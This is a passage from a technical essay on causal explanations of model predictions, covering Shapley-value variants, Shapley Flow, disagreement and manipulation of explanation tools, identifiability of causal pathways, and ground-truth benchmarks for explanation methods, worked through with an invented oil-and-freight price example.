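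- **Conditional:** average over the values they tend to have when the known inputs are as observed. v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]
- **Causal:** average over the values they would have if somebody set the known inputs from outside. v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)]

In these formulas, f is the model, x_S is the actual values of the known inputs, and X_rest is the missing inputs. The conditional version uses the known values as evidence about the missing inputs, while the causal version considers how setting the known inputs to those values would affect the missing ones. For example, high freight costs are evidence that oil is expensive, but raising freight costs doesn't make oil more expensive.

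### The forecast of 1.38, divided again

The economist's price forecast was 0.5 × oil + 0.8 × freight. Both inputs are normally 0, but oil was at 1 and freight at 1.1, so the forecast was 1.38. Of the 1.1 for freight, 0.6 came from oil and 0.5 from the strike. The strike isn't an input, so there are only two scores to calculate, one for oil and one for freight.

With the marginal rule, oil alone gives a forecast of 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, because freight stays at its average of 0. Freight alone gives 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. The order in which the inputs are added makes no difference, so these are the scores.

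With the causal rule, setting oil to 1 also raises freight to 0.6 on average, so oil alone gives 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.98. Setting freight to 1.1 does nothing to oil, so freight alone still gives 0.88. Now the order matters:

- If oil joins before freight, oil adds 0.98 and freight adds 1.38 − 0.98 = 0.40.
- If freight joins before oil, freight adds 0.88 and oil adds 1.38 − 0.88 = 0.50.
- The averages are (0.98 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.74 for oil and (0.40 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.64 for freight.

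A causally ordered version uses only the orders that add causes before their effects. The only such order here adds oil before freight, which gives oil a score of 0.98 and freight a score of 0.40.

The conditional rule needs an extra assumption about how oil and freight vary. If both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, oil's expected value is 0.66 when freight is 1.1, so freight alone gives 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.88 = 1.21.

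| Rule | Forecast from oil alone | Forecast from freight alone | Oil's score | Freight's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Conditional | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.575 | 0.805 |
| Causal, all orders | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Causal, causes before effects | 0.98 | not needed | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Every row adds up to 1.38, so the total doesn't help in choosing between them. The marginal 0.50 is how much the forecast would fall if someone entered a normal oil price and left the freight entry unchanged. An engineer who wants to check the program needs this number. The ordered 0.98 is how much the forecast would fall if the oil price actually returned to normal and brought freight down with it, and the 0.40 is the strike's contribution. An economist who wants to know how expensive oil is affecting shop prices needs these two numbers. They are correct only if the equation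 for freight is correct.

The use of the 0.74 is less clear. It averages the effects of setting oil when freight can respond (0.98) and when freight is held at 1.1 (0.50). No single change to the oil price would lower the forecast by 0.74. In effect, the rule splits the 0.48 that travels from oil through freight equally between the two. The conditional scores instead depend on what the inputs reveal about each other. Oil gets only 0.575 because someone who already knows the freight cost can partly guess the oil price.

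### Scores that use the causal order

The ordered version began with *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), which dropped symmetry, one of the axioms behind ordinary Shapley values. Symmetry requires equal credit for two inputs that carry the same information about the output, but if one input causes the other, a user may want the cause to get all the credit. Without symmetry, the user can give more weight to orders that put causes first, which favours root causes, or to orders that put effects first, which favours immediate causes.

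The user only has to know part of the causal order. To explain a neural network that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight features in the census data. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses. An auditor who saw only the ordinary values could easily have concluded that sex hardly mattered.

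These scores are conditional, however, so they can reflect correlation rather than influence. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that takes obesity and sleep apnoea as inputs but uses only apnoea to predict hours of sleep. If the two conditions are correlated because of a shared genetic predisposition, changing a person's weight would not change the apnoea, but the asymmetric scores would still credit obesity. Causal Shapley values don't, provided the user specifies the source of the correlation. The user therefore has to supply a partial causal order and, for each group of inputs they cannot order, state whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence links them. Users of the R and Python software described in *shapr* (2025) supply the same information.

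Heskes and colleagues tested their method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both days, which is cold for October but warm for December. The marginal scores gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. The ordered scores emphasised the season most, while the causal scores averaged over all orders credited both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this last explanation the most natural, but say user studies are still needed to confirm whether it suits practitioners.

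Heskes and colleagues argue more convincingly that averaging over all orders is safer when the assumed causal order is wrong. Take a program that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent switches is on. The average output is 0.5, so when the output is 1 there is 0.5 to share, and each switch gets 0.25. If the user wrongly declares that switch A influences switch B, the ordered scores become 0 for A and 0.5 for B, while the averaged causal scores stay at 0.25 each. This problem comes from the interaction between the switches. In the linear price model, adding an arrow where there is no influence would leave the scores unchanged. When the causal order is clear from the order of events, as it is for many economic chains, the ordered scores seem the better choice, and Heskes and colleagues accept that they may be.

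One of their mathematical results is relevant to every score that doesn't use a graph. If a user puts all the inputs into one group, the causal scores become the marginal ones when the user attributes every correlation to hidden common causes, and the conditional ones when the user attributes every correlation to mutual influence. So anyone who reads a marginal score as the effect of a real change in oil prices is assuming that oil has no influence on freight, usually without having thought about it.

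### Credit for arrows

Oil's ordered score of 0.98 doesn't show that 0.48 of it depends on freight, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if the government fixed freight costs. Heskes and colleagues' method can split each input's score into a direct and an indirect part, which for oil are 0.50 and 0.48. But if oil also affected shop prices through packaging costs, the indirect part would combine the effects of both routes. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the variables.

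They treat an arrow as a channel that carries the current value of a cause to its effect. While the arrow is off, the effect is calculated from the cause's baseline value. The algorithm starts with every arrow off and switches them on along one route at a time, from a source to the forecast. Every arrow on a route gets credit for the change in the forecast when that route is complete. The algorithm repeats this for different orders and averages the results. For the price forecast, with the strike drawn as a source of its own, the credits are:

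| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Oil to forecast | 0.50 |
| Oil to freight | 0.48 |
| Strike to freight | 0.40 |
| Freight to forecast | 0.88 |

The credit entering freight, 0.48 plus 0.40, equals the 0.88 leaving it, and the same balance holds at every intermediate variable. A line drawn across the graph just before the forecast cuts two arrows, worth 0.50 and 0.88, which are the marginal scores. The ordered scores come from a line just after the sources, which cuts oil's two arrows, worth 0.98 together, and the strike's arrow, worth 0.40. Choosing between the two sets of scores therefore means deciding where the model starts, and in particular whether the equation for freight is part of what needs explaining.

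No line gives 0.74 and 0.64. Wang and colleagues criticise causal Shapley values for reducing a cause's credit merely because one of its effects is also in the graph.

Shapley Flow requires more knowledge than the other methods, because the user has to supply the complete causal graph and a function for each variable in it. For a model of survival based on 9,932 people in an American nutrition survey, Wang and colleagues drew a graph that they call an oversimplification. They added grouping variables, such as "blood protein" as a cause of measured serum protein. The asymmetric score for serum protein was then zero and the credit went to blood protein, even though changing the serum protein entry would change the prediction. An engineer can check the arrows that lead into a model by running it, but checking an arrow such as the one from oil to freight, or from blood protein to serum protein,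 requires studying the economy or the body.

### Disagreement and manipulation

Most users have no graph and rely on LIME, marginal SHAP or similar tools. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted in favour of the denial under one explanation and against it under another. The paper also compares six methods on four datasets and finds that disagreement was common across different types of model. When 24 data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of their responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method,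 or said they did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Nearly all the interviewees knew that the raw numbers from LIME and SHAP aren't comparable, because LIME's are the coefficients of a linear formula and SHAP's are shares of the prediction. At least one of them still expected the methods to agree on which inputs matter most. But the rankings can differ even for the simple price model. In the earlier case of expensive oil and unusually cheap freight, freight ranks first by coefficient, but oil ranks first by Shapley value, with 1.50 against 0.08. Both rankings are correct, since the coefficients measure how much another unit of each input would change the forecast, while the Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to the current forecast.

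*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. The resulting models might be simpler to describe. But the methods can agree and still all fail to tell the user what she wants to know, and their agreement is poor evidence that the explanations are right if the model was trained to produce it.

Manipulation is a more serious worry for an auditor. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that the owner of a racially biased classifier can alter it so that its decisions about real people stay biased while LIME and SHAP return innocuous explanations. This works because both tools judge a model partly by its behaviour on artificial cases. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated the original experiment on the COMPAS data and then tested combinations of LIME and SHAP. Some combinations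 were substantially better at detecting the bias than either tool alone, but an owner who knows which combination the auditor will use might still be able to hide it.

### The impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores can be uninformative even when nobody is trying to deceive. The theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a baseline case to the actual one.

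Two made-up programs each forecast prices from the oil price alone, which has risen from its normal value of 0 to 1. In program A, the forecast equals the oil price. In program B, the forecast climbs to 2 as oil rises to 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 as oil reaches 1. Both programs forecast 0 at the baseline and 1 now, so a complete method has to give oil a score of 1 in both. Yet if oil rises a little further, the forecast goes up in program A and down in program B.

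The theorem generalises this. If a class of models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks are, and the baseline includes cases some distance from the one in question, then any score is compatible with any behaviour near that case. Someone who knows only the score can't be sure of doing better than a coin flip at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. A score of zero also doesn't show that the model is insensitive to an input. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which Liu and co-authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome.

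This result is about the worst case, and it doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour all the usual methods recover exactly. The methods might also work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. A later section covers tests of other methods against known answers.

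### Exact answers to a narrower question

The best defence of marginal scores is that they are exactly right about how a program's inputs affect its output, rather than about causes in the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of the world from the number that someone enters into a program. The numbers entered cause the output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer, and changing one entry doesn't change the others. Intervening on some of the program's inputs is therefore the same as fixing them and averaging over the marginal distribution of the rest, so marginal scores need no causal graph of the world. Some writers call these scores "interventional" for this reason, which is confusing because the intervention is on the program and not on the oil market. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal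 Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, similarly treat explaining a black box as estimating each input's causal effect on the output.

On this view, conditional scores are worse than marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues consider a program that returns its first input and never uses its second, on data where the two inputs always match and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal rule gives all of this to the first input, while the conditional rule gives 0.25 to each, even though the second is unused. If COMPAS took in race but never used it, conditional scores could still give race credit, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data.

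Conditional scores can reverse the sign of an effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old in the nutrition survey who had low serum magnesium. The magnesium level suggested someone older, so learning that the person was only 40 lowered the predicted risk of death. The conditional score therefore made age look protective, although age raised the risk according to both the marginal and the asymmetric scores.

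But marginal scores require running the program on combinations of inputs that never occur. Frye and colleagues found that in the census data this can produce a never-married person whose relationship status is "husband". The manipulation that Slack and colleagues demonstrated depends on such cases. Because the altered classifier is unbiased on many artificial inputs, a marginal score can accurately summarise its behaviour and still give an auditor almost no information about how it treats real applicants.

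The impossibility theorem doesn't refute this defence either. In program B, having oil at 1 instead of 0 does raise the forecast by 1. The mistake is to use that score to predict the effect of a further rise. The defence is sound, but it only helps people who want to know what the score measures, not a loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision.

For questions like hers, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the scores and running the model many times with the changes of interest. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray, with no false alarms and at least a 90 per cent chance of catching a real dependence. The calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number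 of inputs that vary together. Rerunning the model also can't measure the part of oil's effect that travels through freight, unless the user already knows how freight responds to oil.

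## Theory: when several causal stories fit the same forecast

The economist who made the price forecast of 1.38 assumed that expensive oil raises the cost of freight. The forecast could be just as accurate if that assumption were wrong. A shipping boom might instead raise the oil price, because ships burn oil, and leave the same pattern in the records.

Suppose the records cover many years of oil prices (X), freight costs (M) and shop prices (Y). Oil and freight follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and shop prices are 0.5X + 0.8M plus unrelated noise. Two different equations could link oil and freight:

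- If oil drives freight: M = 0.6X + U
- If freight drives oil: X = 0.6M + W

With oil at 1 and freight at 1.1, the forecast is 1.38 under either causal story. If oil drives freight, 0.98 traces to oil and 0.40 to the dock strike, as before. If freight drives oil, then W, oil's own noise, is 1 − 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.34. Freight then contributes 1.21, of which 0.88 is direct and 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 comes from raising the oil price. Only 0.17 traces to oil's own noise, such as a pipeline failure.

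A hidden common cause would also fit. Growth in the world economy could raise both oil and freight without either affecting the other. The three possibilities differ in what would happen if somebody changed one of the two prices:

| What links oil and freight | Rise in shop prices if someone raises oil by 1 | Rise in shop prices if someone raises freight by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil drives freight | 0.98 | 0.80 |
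| Freight drives oil | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 0.50 | 0.80 |

More records of the same kind would not help, because all three possibilities imply exactly the same data. This doesn't matter to a shopkeeper who only wants to know next month's prices, but it does matter to a government considering an oil subsidy, which would lower shop prices almost twice as much if oil drives freight. Economists face the same difficulty when they attribute a forecast to named shocks.

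*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observations are not enough to determine the effects of interventions.

### Which arrows the data can settle

Observations settle some of the arrows in a causal diagram. The evidence comes from *conditional independence*, which means that two variables are unrelated among cases where a third has the same value. In the harbour, the barometer and the wind are correlated, but among days with the same air pressure, the barometer reading gives no further information about the wind. We would expect this if pressure drove both, if the barometer drove the pressure and the pressure drove the wind, or if the wind drove the pressure and the pressure drove the barometer.

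*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) uses graphs of this shape to introduce *Markov equivalence*, which holds between graphs that imply the same conditional independences. No independence test on the harbour's logs could rule out the graph in which the barometer's needle controls the weather, and we reject that graph only because we know how barometers work.

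Two unrelated causes of one effect become correlated when the effect is held fixed. Suppose oil prices and dock strikes both raise freight costs but are unrelated across all months. Among months with equally high freight costs, those with cheap oil are more likely to have had a strike, since something must have made freight expensive. No chain or common cause produces this pattern, so we can infer that both arrows point to freight costs. Statisticians call this shape a *v-structure*. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) recounts Verma and Pearl's proof that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures.

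The price example has no v-structure, because oil and freight, the two causes of shop prices, are linked to each other. Even without hidden causes, the data fit all six ways of ordering the three variables. The economist can cut these to two only because shop prices come last in time. Records of dock strikes could help rule out one of the two. If freight drove oil, strikes would raise the oil price too, so the economist could reject that graph if strikes and oil were unrelated. But a hidden common cause would still be possible, and the effect of raising oil could still be either 0.98 or 0.50.

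Programs for *causal discovery* automate this reasoning. Those that Averin and colleagues survey start with a link between every pair of variables, delete a link whenever they find that its two variables are conditionally independent, and then work out the direction of as many of the remaining links as they can. The result depends on four assumptions.

Under the *causal Markov condition*, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph, not from a numerical coincidence. Averin and colleagues give an example of a cause whose two paths to an outcome cancel exactly. Hesslow's contraceptive pill would be such a case if it caused as much thrombosis as it prevented. A discovery program would then delete the arrow from the pill to thrombosis.

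*Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. If it is false, a program may report a link between two variables that don't affect each other. Some programs, such as FCI, drop this assumption and put a circle at the end of a link when the data don't determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail.

The last assumption is that every statistical test gives the right answer. Averin and colleagues consider this assumption the most fragile in practice. With too little data, a test can miss a real dependence, and the program will delete a true link. One wrong deletion can also make the program get the direction of other arrows wrong.

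Analysts can choose one graph from an equivalence class by making a further assumption. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* mentions the assumption that the noise terms in a bell-curve model all have the same variance. For oil and freight, the choice would then depend on the units. In the units above, the driving variable has a variance of 1 and the other variable's noise has a variance of 0.64, whichever way the arrow points, so neither graph meets the assumption. If the economist multiplies freight costs by 1.25, only the graph in which oil drives freight meets it. If she multiplies them by 0.8, only the graph in which freight drives oil does. The assumption is therefore useful only if analysts have some reason to expect equal noise in the units they are using.

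An experiment would be more convincing. If a new tax raised the oil price and freight costs then rose too, with nothing else changing, the oil price must affect freight costs. But *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes equivalence classes for experimental data too, and some causal graphs remain indistinguishable unless someone intervenes on the variables that would separate them.

### Paths that no experiment can separate

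Even someone who knows the whole causal graph and can run any experiment may be unable to measure the effect along one path. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. In general, no experiment can answer this, although experiments can answer the same question about painkillers.

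The difference is that pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, while headaches affect it only through painkillers. To remove only the antibiotics path, we have to assume that a patient's pneumonia status is what it would be with AZT when we consider its direct effect on survival, but what it would be without AZT when we consider antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a *recanting witness* here because, like a witness who changes their testimony, it takes a different value on each path.

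The smallest graph with this problem has four variables and the arrows Z → R, R → Y, R → V and V → Y. R is the witness. Avin and colleagues prove that the problem arises here by constructing two models with this graph that predict the same result for every experiment but different effects along the path through V.

An invented story about firms makes their models easier to follow. Z is whether oil is expensive, R is whether a firm's freight bill is high, V is whether the firm adds a delivery surcharge, and Y is whether it raises its prices. There are three equally common types of firm:

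| When the freight bill is high | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Only if oil is expensive | Only if oil is normal | Only if oil is normal |
| Model 2 | Always | Only if oil is normal | Never |

A firm might switch to rail when oil is expensive and so have a lower bill. In both models, a firm adds the surcharge exactly when its bill is high. It raises prices if the bill is high, if it has added the surcharge, or for an unrelated reason that applies half the time.

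In both models, two-thirds of firms have a high bill when oil is normally priced and one-third do when it is expensive. So if an experimenter gives some firms normally priced oil and others expensive oil, the results are the same in both models. Five firms in six raise their prices with normally priced oil, and four in six do with expensive oil.

The effect of the path through the surcharge alone is calculated by basing the surcharge on the bill a firm would have with expensive oil, while the direct arrow from bill to prices uses the bill it would have with normal oil. In Model 1, every firm has a high bill in one of these situations, so every firm raises its prices and the path's effect is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. In Model 2, type C firms never have a high bill, and half of them leave their prices alone. The share of firms that raise prices stays at 5/6, so the path has no effect. Telling the models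 apart would require observing the same firm with expensive oil and with normal oil at the same time.

Avin and colleagues proved that recanting witnesses are the only obstacle of this kind when there are no hidden common causes. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the criterion to graphs with hidden common causes. Linear models are an exception because a path's effect is the product of the coefficients along it.

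A forecaster can often avoid the problem by merging paths. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) divides the effect of a treatment among four paths, two of which pass through a recanting witness. Its formulas identify the sum of the effects along those two paths, but neither effect on its own. Likewise, in both models, the total effect of expensive oil through the freight bill is to lower by 1/6 the share of firms that raise prices, and only the split between the surcharge and the rest is unknowable.

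Even without a recanting witness, path effects depend on assumptions that are hard to check. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) discusses one such assumption, that certain variables are independent across different counterfactual worlds. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead links each path effect to an intervention on an expanded graph, which at least makes clear what someone would have to do to measure the effect.

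### What could refute a named pathway

Most verbal explanations don't divide an effect between paths. They name a chain of events that led to the outcome. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, propose a way to test such chains when the outcome is rare. They start from a score introduced in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023):

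- Explanation score = 1 − log P(y | do(x)) / log P(y)

Here x is the proposed cause and y is the outcome. The score is 1 if the cause makes the outcome certain, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the outcome less likely. Because the score uses logarithms, it measures changes in probability in factors of ten. If an event normally happens on 1 day in 10,000 and the cause raises its chance to 1 in 10, that is an increase of three of the four factors of ten needed for certainty, so the score is 3/4.

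Haghighat and Janzing like this scale because it gives the most credit to the rarest event. If an outcome requires both a one-in-a-billion event and a one-in-ten event, the rarer one scores 0.9, while its Shapley value is only about 0.55.

They then define a stricter score for a whole pathway:

- Pathway score = 1 − log P(all events in the pathway | do(root causes)) / log P(y)

The *root causes* are the events that the explanation treats as surprises. Every other event should follow from the ones before it, so the pathway scores well only if the root causes make the whole chain likely.

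Their example is a chain of four events, which we can illustrate with an invented story. A ship runs aground at a harbour entrance on 1 day in 1,000, and the port then always closes. The diverted cargo overwhelms the railway in 1 of every 1,000 closures, and the shops then run out of bread 1 time in 100. Each event happens only if the previous one did, so the shops run out on 1 day in 100 million.

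| Root causes | Probability of the other events | Pathway score |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1/100,000 | 1 − 5/8 = 3/8 |
| Grounding and railway | 1/100 | 1 − 2/8 = 3/4 |
| Grounding, railway and bread shortage | 1 | 1 |

The explanation with the perfect score gets it by treating the bread shortage itself as a surprise, which leaves the last step unexplained. The explanation with two root causes seems better, even though it scores only 3/4.

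A chain can also fail when every link looks strong. Suppose a meteorite has a 1 in 10 billion chance of hitting a power station, and 1 hit in 100 destroys the main transformer, which nothing else can do. Losing the transformer always causes a blackout, but blackouts happen on 1 day in 100 anyway. The meteorite explains the loss of the transformer with a score of 0.83, but only because the transformer is otherwise so safe. The loss of the transformer explains the blackout with a score of 1. Yet the pathway from meteorite to blackout scores slightly below 0, because after a hit the rest of the chain has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, which is no higher than the chance of a blackout on an ordinary day.

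Haghighat and Janzing derive a quick check from this kind of failure. If an event is much rarer than its supposed causes and isn't listed as a root cause, the pathway can't score well. For example, losing the transformer is 100 times rarer than a meteorite hit, and a blackout has a probability of 1 in 100, so the score can't be above 0. A critic needs only the frequencies of the events to run this check.

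They also give three criteria for a good pathway. Every event in it should be relevant to the outcome, there should be few root causes, and the score should be reasonably close to 1 without adding unnecessary root causes. An event doesn't have to be unusual to be relevant. A rise in one variable may matter only because another stayed normal, and the pathway should then include the normal variable as context.

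Such an explanation can be refuted because it specifies which steps worked as usual. Data from ordinary times show how often those steps happen, but the test should be more lenient for a long chain. If three ordinary steps have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, then under Haghighat and Janzing's theorem a result at least that unlikely can occur up to 3 per cent of the time even when every step worked as usual, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single step. The theorem assumes that more extreme causes make extreme effects more likely.

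Another test is whether the source of an explanation believes its own links. Haghighat and Janzing asked Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from the company Anthropic, to describe how an imaginary American became homeless for the long term. In separate conversations, they asked it how likely each step was:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia without steady medication leads to repeated job losses | 0.55 |
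| Job losses lead to eviction | 0.80 |
| Eviction leads to having no family support | 0.05 |
| Having no family support leads to long-term homelessness | 0.20 |

The model put the general chance of long-term homelessness at 0.0005, so the pathway scores only 0.29. The weak step is from eviction to the loss of family support. In the story, the man's parents had died and his sibling had cut contact after a psychotic episode, so an arrow from schizophrenia would make more sense. Haghighat and Janzing picked this answer because its flaw was instructive, so it illustrates the test but doesn't show how often language models make such mistakes.

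They also warn that a high score doesn't prove an explanation, because the calculation assumes the graph is correct. Suppose the harbour master draws an arrow from the barometer to the gale. The chance of a gale is normally 30 per cent, but 80 per cent when the barometer is low, so he calculates a score of 1 − log 0.8 / log 0.3 = 0.81. The true score is 0, since pushing the needle down leaves the chance of a gale at 30 per cent. The test can therefore reveal a bad chain but not which of several graphs that fit the same data is correct.

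### What to report when the graph is in doubt

The economist could report both breakdowns of the 1.38 and say when each is right. With more variables, there may be too many graphs to do this by hand. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) proposed a method called IDA, which calculates the effect that each graph in an equivalence class implies and reports the whole set.

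*A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains that the possible direct causes of a variable are enough for IDA to estimate its possible effects, without listing every graph. If oil has no causes in the graph, the economist can compare shop prices at different oil prices, which gives an effect of 0.98. If freight is a direct cause of oil, she has to hold freight constant, which gives 0.50.

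*A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) suggests researchers can report the smallest and largest of these values as bounds. The full list can be more useful. In a simulated example in *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020), the possible effects were 3, 2, 1.8 and 0. A reader who sees only "between 0 and 3" can't tell that the effect is either absent or at least 1.8.

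The bounds are reliable only if the assumptions of causal discovery hold. In the price example, a hidden cause of oil and freight gives 0.50, which happens to be inside the range. But if economic growth also raised shop prices directly, the coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8 could be wrong, and the true effect might be outside the range.

*Sensitivity analysis* deals with doubts like this by varying an assumption and reporting how the answer changes. Suppose that oil drives freight to some extent, but growth in the world economy also raises both. Let b be the amount by which freight rises when someone raises oil by 1. The total effect of oil on shop prices is then 0.5 + 0.8b. If growth contributes nothing to the correlation between oil and freight, b is 0.6 and the effect is 0.98. If growth accounts for all of it, b is 0 and the effect is 0.50. The economist can report that the effect is at least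 0.80 if b is at least 0.375, and people who know the shipping market can judge whether a b that large is plausible.

For rare events, Haghighat and Janzing give a bound on the error from leaving a common cause out of a pathway. The error is small if the common cause has little influence on the named cause or little direct influence on the outcome.

Sometimes the doubt doesn't affect a decision. If an oil subsidy is worth its cost as long as the effect on shop prices is at least 0.50, and the economist is confident that it is, the government doesn't need to know whether oil drives freight.

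## Benchmarks in which the true causes are known

The economist cannot check her causal graph against the true causes, and researchers who compare explanation methods usually can't check their results that way either. If one method attributes a rejected job application to the applicant's inexperience and another attributes it to her age, the researchers need to know what the model would have returned for the same applicant with more experience, or at a different age. When the application is a row in a table, they can change one entry and rerun the model, but when it is a letter, they need the letter she would have written with that experience or at that age.

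Without such letters, researchers have relied on indirect evidence, such as whether different methods agree. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, and several studies that found many of the popular ones unreliable. Asking people which explanation they find clearer doesn't solve the problem. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, warn that people may find an explanation easier to understand because it matches what they already expected.

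The true causes in an artificial world are known because its designers write them. The designers must still decide whether to grade an explanation against those causes or against what influences the model. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) grades against the causes in the world. It uses a table of zeros and ones, taken from the rules that generated the data, to record whether each input is connected to the outcome. If a model ignored a real cause, an explanation that correctly left it out would lose marks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues grade against the model, even where it relies on a spurious correlation, which is the right choice for testing faithfulness.

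### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, which they believed was the first large benchmark of this kind for natural text. It evaluates explanations in terms of *concepts*, which are features of a text that people can name, in this case the food, service, ambiance and noise in a restaurant review.

Crowdworkers took 2,299 OpenTable reviews and rewrote them as if one aspect of the meal had been different, for example changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and leaving the rest alone. This gave 15,089 texts in all, and five people rated each one from one to five stars. If a model gives the original review four stars and the edited one two, the change in the food has an effect of −2 on the model's output. An explanation method has to predict that effect without seeing the edited review.

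Most of the methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews.

The model's star ratings also differ from people's. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and the rating from BERT, a small language model, by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42. A faithful explanation of this model would therefore overstate by nearly half how much service matters to diners.

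CEBaB's weakness is that its counterfactuals are reviews edited by crowdworkers, who were told to change one aspect and hold everything else constant. The edited reviews therefore can't reflect how changing one aspect would have affected the others.

### Texts from a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the crowdworkers with a structural causal model. They wrote one for each of three datasets:

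- **Workplace violence:** interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse experiences no violence, verbal violence or physical violence.
- **Disease detection:** posts to a medical forum, from which a model predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
- **CV screening:** personal statements, from which a model rates the applicant on a scale of three grades.

One of the published examples is a nurse called James, an African American man who works in psychiatry. In his dataset, a nurse's department comes from this equation, rounded to a whole number:

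- department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

Men are coded as 1 and women as 0, and African American is coded as 0. If the noise for James is 0.8 (an invented figure), the equation gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. To find out what would have happened if James had been a woman, the program sets gender to 0 and keeps the same noise. The result is 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. The program then recalculates every other concept that depends on gender.

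GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes an interview from the concepts, a template with the order of the questions, and a persona with a few facts about the nurse. For the counterfactual, it writes the interview again from the new concepts, with the same template and persona and no randomness in its choice of words. Toker and colleagues use the difference between a model's outputs for the two interviews as the reference effect for grading explanations.

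The explanations covered five models. Three small ones, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5, were trained on 1,500 texts from each dataset, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o received only instructions.

### Two measures and eight methods

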